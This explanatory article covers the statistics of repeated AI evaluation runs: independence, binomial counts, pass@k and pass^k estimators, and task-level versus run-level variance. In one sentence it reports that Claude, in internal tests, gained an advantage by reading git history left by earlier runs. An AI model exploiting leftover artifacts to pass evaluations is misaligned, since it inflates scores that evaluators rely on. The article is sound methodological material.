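# Do repeated runs of one task count as independent trials in AI capability evaluations?

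## What a pass count reports and what an independent trial requires

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do by giving it a task and checking the result against a standard of success. The same system often succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next with no setting changed, so evaluators repeat the task and publish a count. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published one such count in April 2026, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI had built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which the attacker has to get from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

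A pass count of "3 of 10" records that three of ten attempts succeeded, which requires no assumptions. A reader makes assumptions when turning that record into a rate of 30%, putting a margin of error on it, and expecting the eleventh attempt to succeed with about that probability. The ten attempts may provide ten separate pieces of evidence about one underlying success rate, as ten tosses of a bent coin would, or fewer if something made the attempts succeed or fail together.

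### Task, run, configuration and pass count

A task is a fixed problem with defined inputs and success criteria. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it in almost the same way. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the opening instruction to the verdict. Anthropic calls this a trial, AISI calls it an attempt, and other authors call it a sample or a rollout.

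The configuration is everything the evaluator holds fixed across runs: the model version, the company serving the model, the prompt, the tools, the sampling settings, the budget, the environment and the grader (the person or program that decides whether a run succeeded). NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI-testing bodies, warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. A new version of the model is a new configuration, so the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* needs its own count.

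A pass count is the number of successful runs out of the number counted, such as 3 of 10.

### Where a run's randomness comes from

If the configuration stays fixed, any difference between runs must come from something else. The most familiar source is token sampling. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so one would expect every run to come out the same.

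Repeated runs can differ even at temperature 0. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that involve fixing real software bugs. One of them, Qwen3-32B, solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks across ten runs at temperature 0 in one setup. The results vary because servers process many requests in a batch and spread the arithmetic over parallel hardware. This can change the order of the additions in long sums, which slightly changes the rounding and occasionally changes which token ranks highest. The variation may therefore come from other traffic on the server rather than from a random-number generator.

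The test environment also adds variation. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list slow responses, rate limits, unstable external services, and the testing software's retry and timeout rules. In their experiments, they cut off each query after 120 seconds and scored a timeout as a wrong answer, so a slow server could turn a success into a failure. In a comparison in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical tasks in a command-line environment, differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and least computing resources. Such differences between configurations add randomness to repeated runs of a single configuration only when the evaluator doesn't hold resources fixed and they vary from run to run.

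Some tasks include another actor. Tests of customer-service agents usually need a second language model to play the customer. That model samples its own tokens, so the conversation could differ between runs even if the agent behaved identically. A human or automated defender would have the same effect in a cyberattack test, though AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders.

Finally, the grader can contribute to the spread in a pass count. A language model that marks an essay against a rubric may pass the essay once and fail it the next time, whereas a program that compares a database with the expected final state gives the same verdict every time.

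### Bernoulli trials, independence and exchangeability

A Bernoulli trial is an event with two possible outcomes, success or failure, and a definite probability of success, written p. One toss of a fair coin is a Bernoulli trial with p = 0.5 if heads counts as success. One roll of a fair die is another, with p = 1/6 if a six counts as success. A bent coin also has a definite probability of landing heads, even if nobody has measured it.

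Two trials are independent when learning the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the other. Successive rolls of a fair die are independent, so the chance of a six is still 1/6 after three sixes in a row. If two people read the same roll, their readings are not independent. Each has a 1/6 chance of reading a six, but if the first person reads a six, the second will too.

Trials are identically distributed when they all have the same p. The two readings of one die are identically distributed but not independent. If you roll an ordinary die and then a twenty-sided one, counting a one as success each time, the two rolls are independent but have different probabilities of success, 1/6 and 1/20. Statisticians call trials IID when they are both independent and identically distributed.

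Exchangeability is a weaker property, which holds when every ordering of the same outcomes is equally likely. Suppose a bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads nine times in ten and one that lands heads one time in ten. Someone draws a coin without looking and tosses it repeatedly. The tosses are exchangeable, so heads-heads-tails is exactly as likely as tails-heads-heads. But they are not independent for a person who doesn't know which coin was drawn. For that person, the chance of heads is 0.5 before any toss and rises to 0.82 after one head, because that head makes it much more likely that the coin is the one that favors heads. A person who knows which coin was drawn learns nothing from the first toss, and for that person the tosses are IID.

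Evaluators who assume independence generally mean that runs are independent given the task, as flips are to someone who knows the coin's bias. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat the runs of a task as IID Bernoulli trials conditional on that task's own success probability. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work with eight attempts at each of 25 tasks, likewise states that its figures can be read as the probability that fresh attempts will all succeed only if the attempts are IID given the task and a fixed configuration.

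### The binomial formula

If n runs are IID Bernoulli trials with success probability p, the probability of exactly k successes is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs succeed. Take n = 10 and p = 0.3. Any particular order of three successes and seven failures has probability 0.3³ × 0.7⁷, or about 0.0022. There are 120 such orders, and 120 × 0.0022 gives 0.267. The other counts follow in the same way.

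| Successes in 10 runs, p = 0.3 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 12.1% |
| 2 | 23.3% |
| 3 | 26.7% |
| 4 | 20.0% |
| 5 | 10.3% |
| 6 | 3.7% |
| 7 or more | 1.1% |

The average count is np, here 3. The standard deviation, which measures how far counts typically stray from that average, is the square root of np(1 − p), here √2.1, or about 1.45 successes. Dividing by the ten runs gives a standard deviation of about 14.5 percentage points for the success rate. A system with a true p of 0.3 will score exactly 3 of 10 about a quarter of the time, and will score 2, 3 or 4 about 70% of the time.

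That calculation depends heavily on the runs being independent. If each run had the same 30% chance of success but all ten always succeeded or failed together, the average count would still be 3, but the only possible counts would be 0 and 10, and the standard deviation would be 4.6.

### What has to hold for the formula to apply

The formula allows only success or failure, so the evaluator has to decide how to treat a run that ended in neither, usually because of a server crash. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of business tasks with 20 runs each, counts system errors as failures. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster training of AI agents, records them separately and allows a replacement run. If ten runs produce three successes, five failures and two crashes, the first rule gives 3 of 10, while the second could give anything from 3 to 5 of 10 after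 two replacement runs. Both counts are valid, but they measure different things. Under the first rule, p is the chance that the agent succeeds and its infrastructure works throughout the run. Replacing crashed runs may also bias the count, because long runs have more time to crash and may succeed more or less often than other runs.

The probability of success, p, must also be the same for every run. Milletarì and Kundu write that "repeated attempts randomize the outcome, not this underlying probability." Sources of randomness do not in themselves break this condition. If each run independently has a 50% chance of meeting a busy server, and p is 0.2 when the server is busy and 0.4 when it is quiet, then every run is a Bernoulli trial with p = 0.3. A systematic change does break the condition. If an evaluator rewords the prompt after five of ten runs, p might be 0.5 before the change and 0.1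 after it. The expected number of successes is still 3, and the standard deviation, 1.30, is slightly smaller than the binomial formula predicts, but no run had a 30% chance of success, and the next one will not either.

The third condition is that no run influences another. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an advantage by reading the git history, a log of file changes, left by earlier runs. The usual precaution is to start every run from a clean environment. *ThunderSync*'s protocol does this, also clears the agent's history, and passes no solution or feedback from one attempt to the next. In its post, AISI does not explain how it reset the simulated network between attempts, or whether it ran them in sequence or in parallel.

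A clean start prevents anything left over from one run from affecting another, but statistical independence also requires that the runs have no common cause. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a study of how agents recover from failures, the experimenters sent every request with a fresh context (the text given to the model) and in shuffled order. They add that this reduces confounding from request order but "does not establish independent provider sampling".

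Lastly, the number of runs must not depend on the results. Someone who tosses a coin until the third head will always report three heads, and only the number of tosses varies. With p = 0.3, the third success falls on exactly the tenth run 8% of the time, whereas the binomial formula gives a 26.7% chance of three successes in ten runs. The published result would be "3 of 10" in both cases. An evaluator who always stopped at the first success, and divided one by the number of runs, would report an average rate of about 52% for a system whose p is 0.3. *ThunderSync*'s protocol guards against this by allowing three attempts per task, with no fourth chosen in response to the grader's feedback. AISI averaged over ten runs for three different models at its full budget, which suggests that it set the number beforehand, though AISI doesn't state this in the post.

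### Dependence inside a run

None of these conditions concerns what happens within a run, where each step of an attack or a bug fix normally builds on the one before. Bjarnason and colleagues traced two runs of Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, on a task from the web framework Django. The two runs produced identical text for 93 tokens. From the 94th, one run's text described a plan to search for a particular class in the code, and the other's described a plan to check the source code more generally. The first run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

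Runs can be independent of each other even when early steps within a run affect later ones. In a game of snakes and ladders, each position depends heavily on the one before it, and one early ladder can decide the game, but two games played with fresh rolls are still independent. The Bernoulli model treats the whole run as one trial, so a single probability of success, p, covers everything from the first token to the verdict. A longer or more fragile chain of steps may well change p, but that alone is no reason to think that one run's result helps predict the next.

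*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) distinguishes less sharply between steps within a run and separate runs. It describes how each step conditions the next, then remarks that "independence assumptions become less credible". That is plainly right for the steps of one run, but for separate runs the argument also needs a cause that affects more than one of them.

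### Four views of the count

Some evaluators hold that reruns of a task under a fixed configuration, each started afresh, are independent Bernoulli trials, so the binomial formula applies to the number of passes. Others accept this for the task in question but hold that its reruns give no information about success on other tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction in *New Report* between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. A third group holds that reruns share causes, such as a server or a time of day, so ten reruns can carry less information than ten independent trials. Still others think a success rate is the wrong summary, because a count of passes leaves out how far each run got and how much budget it had.

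## The case that reruns are independent trials

A model's weights do not change during use, and each run starts with an empty context and new random numbers. If the evaluator also restores the environment to its starting state, nothing carries over from the first run to the second, so the first result should not change the odds of the second.

Many researchers rely on this argument. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) treats the outputs of repeated calls as IID solely because each call gets a fresh context window. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which measures how often a model fails when given the same prompt repeatedly, models every response as an independent Bernoulli trial. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) questions independence when a user gives a model one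 task after another in a continuing interaction, but accepts it for benchmarks that start each task afresh.

The argument can be made exact. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out, a model's output is a deterministic function of its inputs once those inputs include the state of the random-number generator and the details of the arithmetic. The same reasoning extends to a whole run, whose outcome is

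X = f(s, R, E)

Here s is the starting state (the weights, prompt, tools and files), and R is the random numbers the software uses to pick tokens. E is everything the outside world contributes during the run, such as tool responses, a simulated customer's replies and other traffic on the server. The evaluator holds s fixed. Suppose each run draws its own R and E from the same distributions, independently of other runs. The outcomes are then IID, because functions of independent quantities are independent.

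Evaluators can do much to secure s and R. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran each of several agent-model pairings 52 times on one coding task. They gave every run its own container, a sealed-off software environment, and report that "nothing carries over between them". Computers generate random numbers with a deterministic algorithm, but two streams with different starting values, or seeds, behave like separate random draws for practical purposes. E is harder to control, so most of the disagreement about independence concerns it.

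### The conditional Bernoulli model

Milletarì and Kundu give the view its statistical form. In their model, a run of a task x produces a trajectory y: the agent's actions, the states of the environment, and any exchanges with a user. The grader marks the trajectory r(x, y) = 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The task's success probability is then the average mark over every trajectory that the configuration could produce, with each trajectory weighted by how likely it is:

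p(x) = E[r(x, y)]

Given p, the runs are IID Bernoulli trials, so the binomial formula applies to the pass count.

This definition explains their remark that repetition randomizes the outcome without changing the probability. An agent may happen to open the right file early and finish easily. Because p already averages over such trajectories, the lucky run had the same p as the others. The value of p depends on the combination of agent, task and grader, so a stricter grader, a different agent or an edit to the task would change it.

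In this model, Milletarì and Kundu assume that runs are independent given p. They do not test this assumption, and they leave the extension to dependent runs for future work.

### Variation redrawn for every run

Runs can meet different conditions and still share one p, as in the earlier example of a server that is busy half the time. The same holds for any hidden conditions, as long as they are drawn independently for each run.

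Let sᵢ be the hidden condition that run i meets, let w(s) be the probability of meeting condition s, and let p(s) be the chance of success under it. The probability of any particular sequence of outcomes x₁, …, xₙ is a sum over all the combinations of hidden conditions:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ w(s₁)P(x₁ | s₁) × … × w(sₙ)P(xₙ | sₙ)

Each hidden condition appears in only one factor, so the sum of products splits into a product of sums:

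P(x₁, …, xₙ) = [Σ w(s)P(x₁ | s)] × … × [Σ w(s)P(xₙ | s)]

Each bracket equals the average success probability, Σ w(s)p(s), if that run succeeded, and one minus that average if it failed. The product of the brackets is therefore the formula for n IID Bernoulli trials. The evaluator does not need to know which conditions the runs met, or even that the conditions varied.

If a service sends each run to one of two servers with equal chance, and runs succeed with probability 0.9 on the good server and 0.3 on the bad one, the average success probability is 0.6. Two runs both succeed with probability ¼ × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.36, which is 0.6², as independence requires. Over ten runs, the number of passes is exactly binomial with p = 0.6, so it has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 1.55.

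The binomial variance of 2.4 already includes the variation between servers, so that margin should not be widened to allow for it. Chance within each run contributes 1.5 of the variance, and the random assignment to servers contributes 0.9. If the evaluator instead sent exactly five runs to each server, the 0.9 would be removed and the standard deviation would fall to 1.22. This result depends on each run being assigned to a server separately. If all ten runs shared a single random assignment, the counts would vary far more.

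Some benchmarks create this kind of variation on purpose. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer-service tasks, such as returning an order or changing a flight, with a simulated customer. The customer's instructions and the database's response to a given action stay the same across runs, but the customer's wording changes. A curt or confusing customer may well lower the agent's chances in one run, but the next run gets a new conversation, so the variation only contributes to the average success rate.

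### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators also use a pass count to answer questions about several runs together. A programmer who can test each solution automatically may want to know pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. A company that puts an agent in front of customers cares more about pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If the runs are IID and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k, but p is not known.

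Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They made 200 runs on each of 164 programming tasks and used all of them to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs passes, for k up to 100. Making only k runs per task and checking whether any passed would have given a noisier estimate.

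Their estimator counts groups. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k runs from the n that took place. If c runs succeeded, then n − c failed, and C(n − c, k) of the groups contain nothing but failures. The share of groups with at least one success is

pass@k estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench and estimate it in the same way, from the share of groups in which every run succeeded:

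pass^k estimate = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose 3 of 10 runs succeed and k = 2. Ten runs form 45 pairs. In 21 pairs both runs failed, in 21 exactly one succeeded, and in 3 both succeeded. The estimate of pass@2 is 24/45, or 53.3%, and the estimate of pass^2 is 3/45, or 6.7%.

A simpler method puts the observed rate of 0.3 straight into the formulas for known p. The two methods give different answers for every k above 1:

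| k, with 3 passes in 10 runs | pass@k, by groups | 1 − 0.7^k | pass^k, by groups | 0.3^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 51.0% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 70.8% | 65.7% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 91.7% | 83.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 100% | 94.2% | 0% | 0.01% |

The simpler method is biased because it amounts to drawing k runs from the ten with replacement, so the same run can come up twice. With k = 2 there are 100 ordered draws, and 10 of them pair a run with itself. Such a pair always agrees, so on average the method overestimates the chance of two failures and the chance of two successes. Milletarì and Kundu note that reusing an observed run is not equivalent to getting a fresh one. If the true p is 0.3 and an evaluator repeats the set of ten runs many times, the simpler method's estimates average 48.9% for pass@2 and 11.1% for pass^2, while the true values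 are 51% and 9%. Chen and colleagues found that the method still underestimates pass@k even when n is more than five times k.

The group estimators have no such bias. Chen and colleagues prove this for pass@k by averaging the share of all-failure groups over the binomial distribution of c. The proof rests on the identity

C(n − c, k) × C(n, c) / C(n, k) = C(n − k, c)

which turns the average into

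(1 − p)^k × Σ C(n − k, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − k − c)

The sum includes all the binomial probabilities for n − k runs, so it equals 1. This leaves (1 − p)^k, the true chance that k runs all fail.

An unbiased estimate can still be poor. At k = 8 the table gives 100% because there are only seven failures, so every group of eight runs must include a success. At k = 10 there is only one group, so the estimate of pass@10 must be either 0 or 100%. Chen and colleagues avoided this by doing at least twice as many runs as their largest k.

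The formula also gives nonsense if n counts something other than runs. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe implementations that set n to the number of unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) and c to the number that passed. A single program that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1, though both programs fail. In their simulated benchmark, this error produced scores of 0.96 to 0.98 for agents whose correct scores were between 0 and 0.12. The tests all check one program from one run, so they count as one trial.

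With several tasks, evaluators estimate pass@k or pass^k for each task before averaging across tasks. Yao and colleagues found that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs on the retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. Raising 0.61 to the eighth power gives only 2%, because this ignores the differences between easy and hard tasks.

### Groups larger than the number of runs

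Chen and colleagues' proof uses the binomial formula, so it assumes independent runs. But for k up to n, both estimators are unbiased under the weaker condition that the runs are exchangeable. Every group of k exchangeable runs has the same chance of all failing. The estimator averages over all such groups, so on average it gives that chance, whether or not the runs are independent.

The bag in the earlier example holds two bent coins, whose chances of heads are 0.9 and 0.1. If someone draws one at random, the chance of at least one head in two tosses is 1 − (½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.9²), or 59%. If the person repeatedly draws a coin anew and tosses it ten times, the group estimate will average 59%. Putting the overall rate of 50% into the independence formula gives 75%, which is far too high.

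The estimate then gives the chance of success only for k runs that share whatever conditions the n observed runs shared. Ten runs from one afternoon yield an unbiased estimate for five runs on an afternoon like that one, but not necessarily for five runs on five different days.

When k is larger than n, there are no groups of k runs to count. An evaluator who wants to predict the result of 1,000 runs from 100 has to use 1 − (1 − p)^k or some other model, and exchangeability no longer helps. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove a similar limit for evaluations that draw tasks at random and run each one n times. Even with unlimited tasks, the counts determine pass@k up to k = n but generally not beyond it.

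Suppose that in a second bag, 16 of every 41 coins never land heads, and the other 25 land heads 82% of the time. If each coin is tossed twice, both bags give two heads 41% of the time, one head 18% of the time and no heads 41% of the time, so we can't tell the bags apart however many coins we toss. With 50 tosses per coin, 99.7% of coins from the first bag land heads at least once, compared with only 61% from the second. The coins could stand for tasks, or for hidden conditions that a group of runs shares.

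*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) extrapolates from between 1 and 100 runs per task to predict pass@k for k up to 1,000, and checks the predictions against 10,000 withheld runs per task. Singh and Singh do not reject such methods, but their result means that the methods' accuracy must come from assumptions about the distribution of p, which the counts alone cannot supply.

If runs of a single task are independent and identically distributed, each succeeds with the same probability p. Enough runs will give a precise estimate of p, and the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k for every k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula from independence and compares it with data from 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts that ask for harmful content. On each problem and prompt, the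 chance that all k attempts fail fell exponentially with k, as the formula predicts.

This evidence for independence is weaker than it appears. The work that supplied the mathematics data used Chen and colleagues' estimator, and if the curves for single tasks come from it too, they would look exponential almost regardless of how the runs were related. With c passes in n runs, it estimates the chance that k runs all fail as C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), which is very close to (1 − c/n)^k for any c when n is much larger than k. The estimator uses only the total number of passes, so a thousand successes in one streak would give the same curve as a thousand scattered ones.

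### Runs that are copies

Starting each run with a fresh context does not guarantee that the runs are independent. If the random numbers and everything in the environment are also the same, then X = f(s, R, E) gives the same outcome every time. Suppose that 30% of seeds lead to success on a task, and an evaluator picks one seed at random and uses it for all ten runs. The count will be 10 of 10 with probability 30% and 0 of 10 with probability 70%. An evaluator who assumed the runs were independent would calculate the probability of ten passes at p = 0.3 as about 6 in a million.

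The conditional Bernoulli model still holds trivially in this case. If the seed is part of the configuration, p is either 0 or 1, and one run is enough to tell which. If the evaluator wants the success rate across seeds, the ten runs amount to a sample of one. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which develops tests for whether a model has degraded, likewise notes that if every rerun of a whole benchmark produces the same counts, more reruns don't increase statistical significance.

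Copies can arise in three ways. The simplest is a cache that stores a response and returns it when the same request comes in again. Researchers also sometimes reuse stored responses to save money. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) simulates a majority vote among fresh outputs by drawing at random from a stored pool. This is a sensible approximation if the pool is large, but a million draws from a pool of 50 outputs still contain only the information in those 50.

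The second way is deterministic decoding, at temperature 0, but on ordinary servers this rarely produces exact copies of long outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The lab traced the differences to changes in batch size. With replacement code that does each calculation in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

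Repeated runs may produce different answers even on an otherwise idle server. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines requests sent one at a time, with no other traffic. Servers often keep the intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins the same way. This reuse changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, which alters the rounding and can change the answer. It is also a small exception to the claim that nothing carries over between runs, since the first of ten runs may store calculations that the other nine reuse. But this reuse passes on no information about the first run's solution, so it gives no obvious reason to expect one success to make another more likely.

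A reused seed is the third way. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same weights, context, seed and arithmetic will generate the same text at any temperature, because they make the same draw from the same probabilities at every step. Some commercial services accept a seed but offer only best-effort reproducibility, since the provider may change the underlying system. A seed also doesn't fix what a web page or database returns. Two agent runs with the same seed could stay identical until a tool returns something different and then apply the same random numbers to different probabilities, which would make them neither copies nor clearly independent.

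LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an optional mode that makes SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, give identical outputs for identical requests. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for what should have been the same request, while the deterministic mode always produced one. In deterministic mode, the same input and seed also give the same output at temperatures above 0. The mode slowed the system by about 34% on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

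Slowdowns have kept such systems out of most everyday use. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test with eleven simultaneous requests, in which the one request that needed a reproducible output forced the whole batch through slower code and cut throughput by 56%. The slowdown is shrinking, though. *CoRun* (2026) gets identical outputs by controlling the size and shape of each calculation, and runs 15% to 324% faster than the method introduced by Thinking Machines Lab.

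Deterministic serving can make runs identical, but it can also make the case for independence nearly conclusive. If the output depends only on the input and the seed, other users' traffic is no longer part of E. If the evaluator also picks a new random seed for every run and uses a sealed environment with no live data, the outcomes are IID by construction, apart from effects such as a slow server causing a timeout. Anyone with the seeds and the same setup could also reproduce each run exactly.

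### The serving system as part of the configuration

Evaluators who test a commercial model over the internet seldom have that much control. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the agent versions and model names in their experiment, but could not fix the hosted models' software builds, load or routing, which they write can change at any time. They write that their measured variation "includes whatever changed while the runs were made", so it reflects the agent, the model and the hosting service together.

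Supporters of independence can accept this if they narrow their claim. The success probability describes one task under one configuration, which includes the state of the serving system during the runs. In the example with two servers, the success probability p is 0.6 only while each server gets half of the runs. If the provider retires the bad server, p becomes 0.9, and if it starts sending four runs in five there, p becomes 0.42. After either change, the next ten runs would have a different success probability even if the original ten were independent and their margin of error was correct.

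## The case that reruns inform only about the one task

If every run of a task is an independent Bernoulli trial, enough runs can establish p, the system's success rate on that task. But most readers want to know about a wider ability, such as how well the system attacks corporate networks or fixes software bugs in general. A hundred reruns of one task may provide little more evidence about that wider ability than a single run would. Similarly, tossing one coin from a bag of bent coins 100 times reveals that coin's bias but samples the bag only once.

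### The same error in psychology and ecology

Psychologists ran into this problem in experiments on language. To find out whether people recognize nouns faster than verbs, a researcher might time many people on the same short lists of words. The usual analysis treated the people as a sample from a population but the words as a "fixed effect", as though no other words existed. The psychologist Herbert Clark objected in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) that words vary just as people do. If the nouns on the list happen to be easy, testing more people only makes the researcher surer of a difference that a new list might not reproduce. Clark describes the resulting statistical claims as "not just false but often wildly exaggerated" on a web page that summarizes this and other work, *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*.

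Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976) showed that, in extreme cases, the standard tests found a nonexistent difference at least ten times as often as they should have. But Clark's proposed correction was far too cautious in some cases, such as when the words differed little.

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, use an imaginary cat-food trial to explain the problem. Every day for 28 days, a tester feeds a cat one recipe in the morning and another in the evening, which gives 56 measurements. But only seven cats take part, one for each day of the week. The measurements are independent once we know each recipe's appeal and each cat's tastes, but they are weaker evidence about cats in general than measurements from 56 different cats.

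Ecologists call this error pseudoreplication, a term Hurlbert (1984) introduced in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. In one of Hurlbert's examples, an ecologist wants to know whether maple leaves rot at different rates one meter and ten meters down in a lake. The ecologist sinks eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth and finds a statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that the two spots differ, but not that the two depths do, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert examined 176 experimental studies and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics.

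Reruns correspond to the bags, and tasks correspond to the spots. Hurlbert faults the combination of a design and a claim, so the same eight bags can be sound evidence for one conclusion but pseudoreplication when used to support another.

### Two targets

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this reasoning to language models. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions, and warns that a standard error computed as if all answers to all questions were independent will be wrong. (A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate, and a 95% margin of error is roughly twice as large.)

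Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name the two possible targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, US government guidance published by NIST. "Benchmark accuracy" is the average success probability over the benchmark's own tasks, and "generalized accuracy" is the average over the task population, which is all the potential tasks that resemble them.

Estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy usually start from the same average score but need different margins of error. More independent runs can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as anyone likes. They can't do this for generalized accuracy because, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, even knowing a model's accuracy on the tested tasks perfectly would leave its accuracy on untested tasks uncertain. NIST notes that two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark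 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### How the variance splits

Suppose an evaluator draws M tasks at random from a population and runs each one n times. The system succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ. Across the population, these probabilities have mean μ and variance τ², where τ² measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this system. The evaluator averages the M observed success rates to estimate μ.

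The estimate can miss μ because results vary by chance between runs of the same task. Given pᵢ, the observed success rate on task i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n, by the binomial formula. Let w be the population average of p(1 − p). Averaging over M separate tasks divides the variance by M, so this chance variation adds w/(nM) to the variance of the estimate.

The estimate can also miss because the draw of tasks was lucky or unlucky. Even with unlimited runs, the average of M randomly drawn success probabilities has variance τ²/M. By a standard result, the law of total variance, the two parts add up:

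variance of the average = (τ² + w/n) / M

More runs per task shrink only w/n, whereas more tasks shrink both parts.

Suppose that half of all tasks have p = 0.9 and the other half have p = 0.1. Then μ = 0.5. Every success probability is 0.4 away from that mean, so τ² = 0.16. Since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both kinds of task, w = 0.09. An evaluator who can afford 100 runs might divide them in any of these ways:

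| Design | Standard error for the task population | Standard error for the tested tasks alone | Pooled binomial formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 100 runs | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 10 tasks, 10 runs each | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The pooled formula, √(0.5 × 0.5/100), assumes that all 100 runs are independent draws from the population. It gives the correct standard error, 0.05, for 100 tasks run once each, but the true standard error for a single task run 100 times is eight times as large. In practice, an evaluator with a single task would calculate an even smaller standard error, because about 90 or about 10 of the runs would pass, and the formula gives 0.03 for either rate. The 100 results would contain no evidence that other tasks behave differently.

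Milletarì and Kundu simulated a less extreme case, with 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, whose success probabilities they drew uniformly between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 0.48. Its standard error was 0.073 when they grouped the runs by task, but 0.025 when they treated all 400 runs as separate tasks. With more runs per task, the ungrouped standard error kept falling toward zero, while the grouped one leveled off.

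The standard error can also be too large. Suppose the 100 tasks, 50 of each kind, are the whole target, as they would be for a company that needs an agent for exactly those 100 jobs. A new evaluation would use the same tasks, so τ² drops out and the standard error is √(0.09/100) = 0.03. The pooled formula gives 0.05, which is too large. In real data from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found that intervals based on the spread of scores across questions were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy.

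But an evaluator with one run per task can't calculate the 0.03, because they can't tell from a single pass or failure whether the task's p was 0.9 or 0.1. Two runs per task are enough to estimate w. The results of a task's two runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so w is half the expected share of tasks with one pass and one failure. In the example, that share is 18%.

Comparing two models on the same tasks removes some of the variation between tasks, since a hard task usually lowers both scores. Suppose a second model's success probability is exactly 0.05 higher on every task in the example. With ten tasks and ten runs each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.04 if both models get the same ten tasks, and 0.18 if each gets its own ten. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever practical.

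### The design effect

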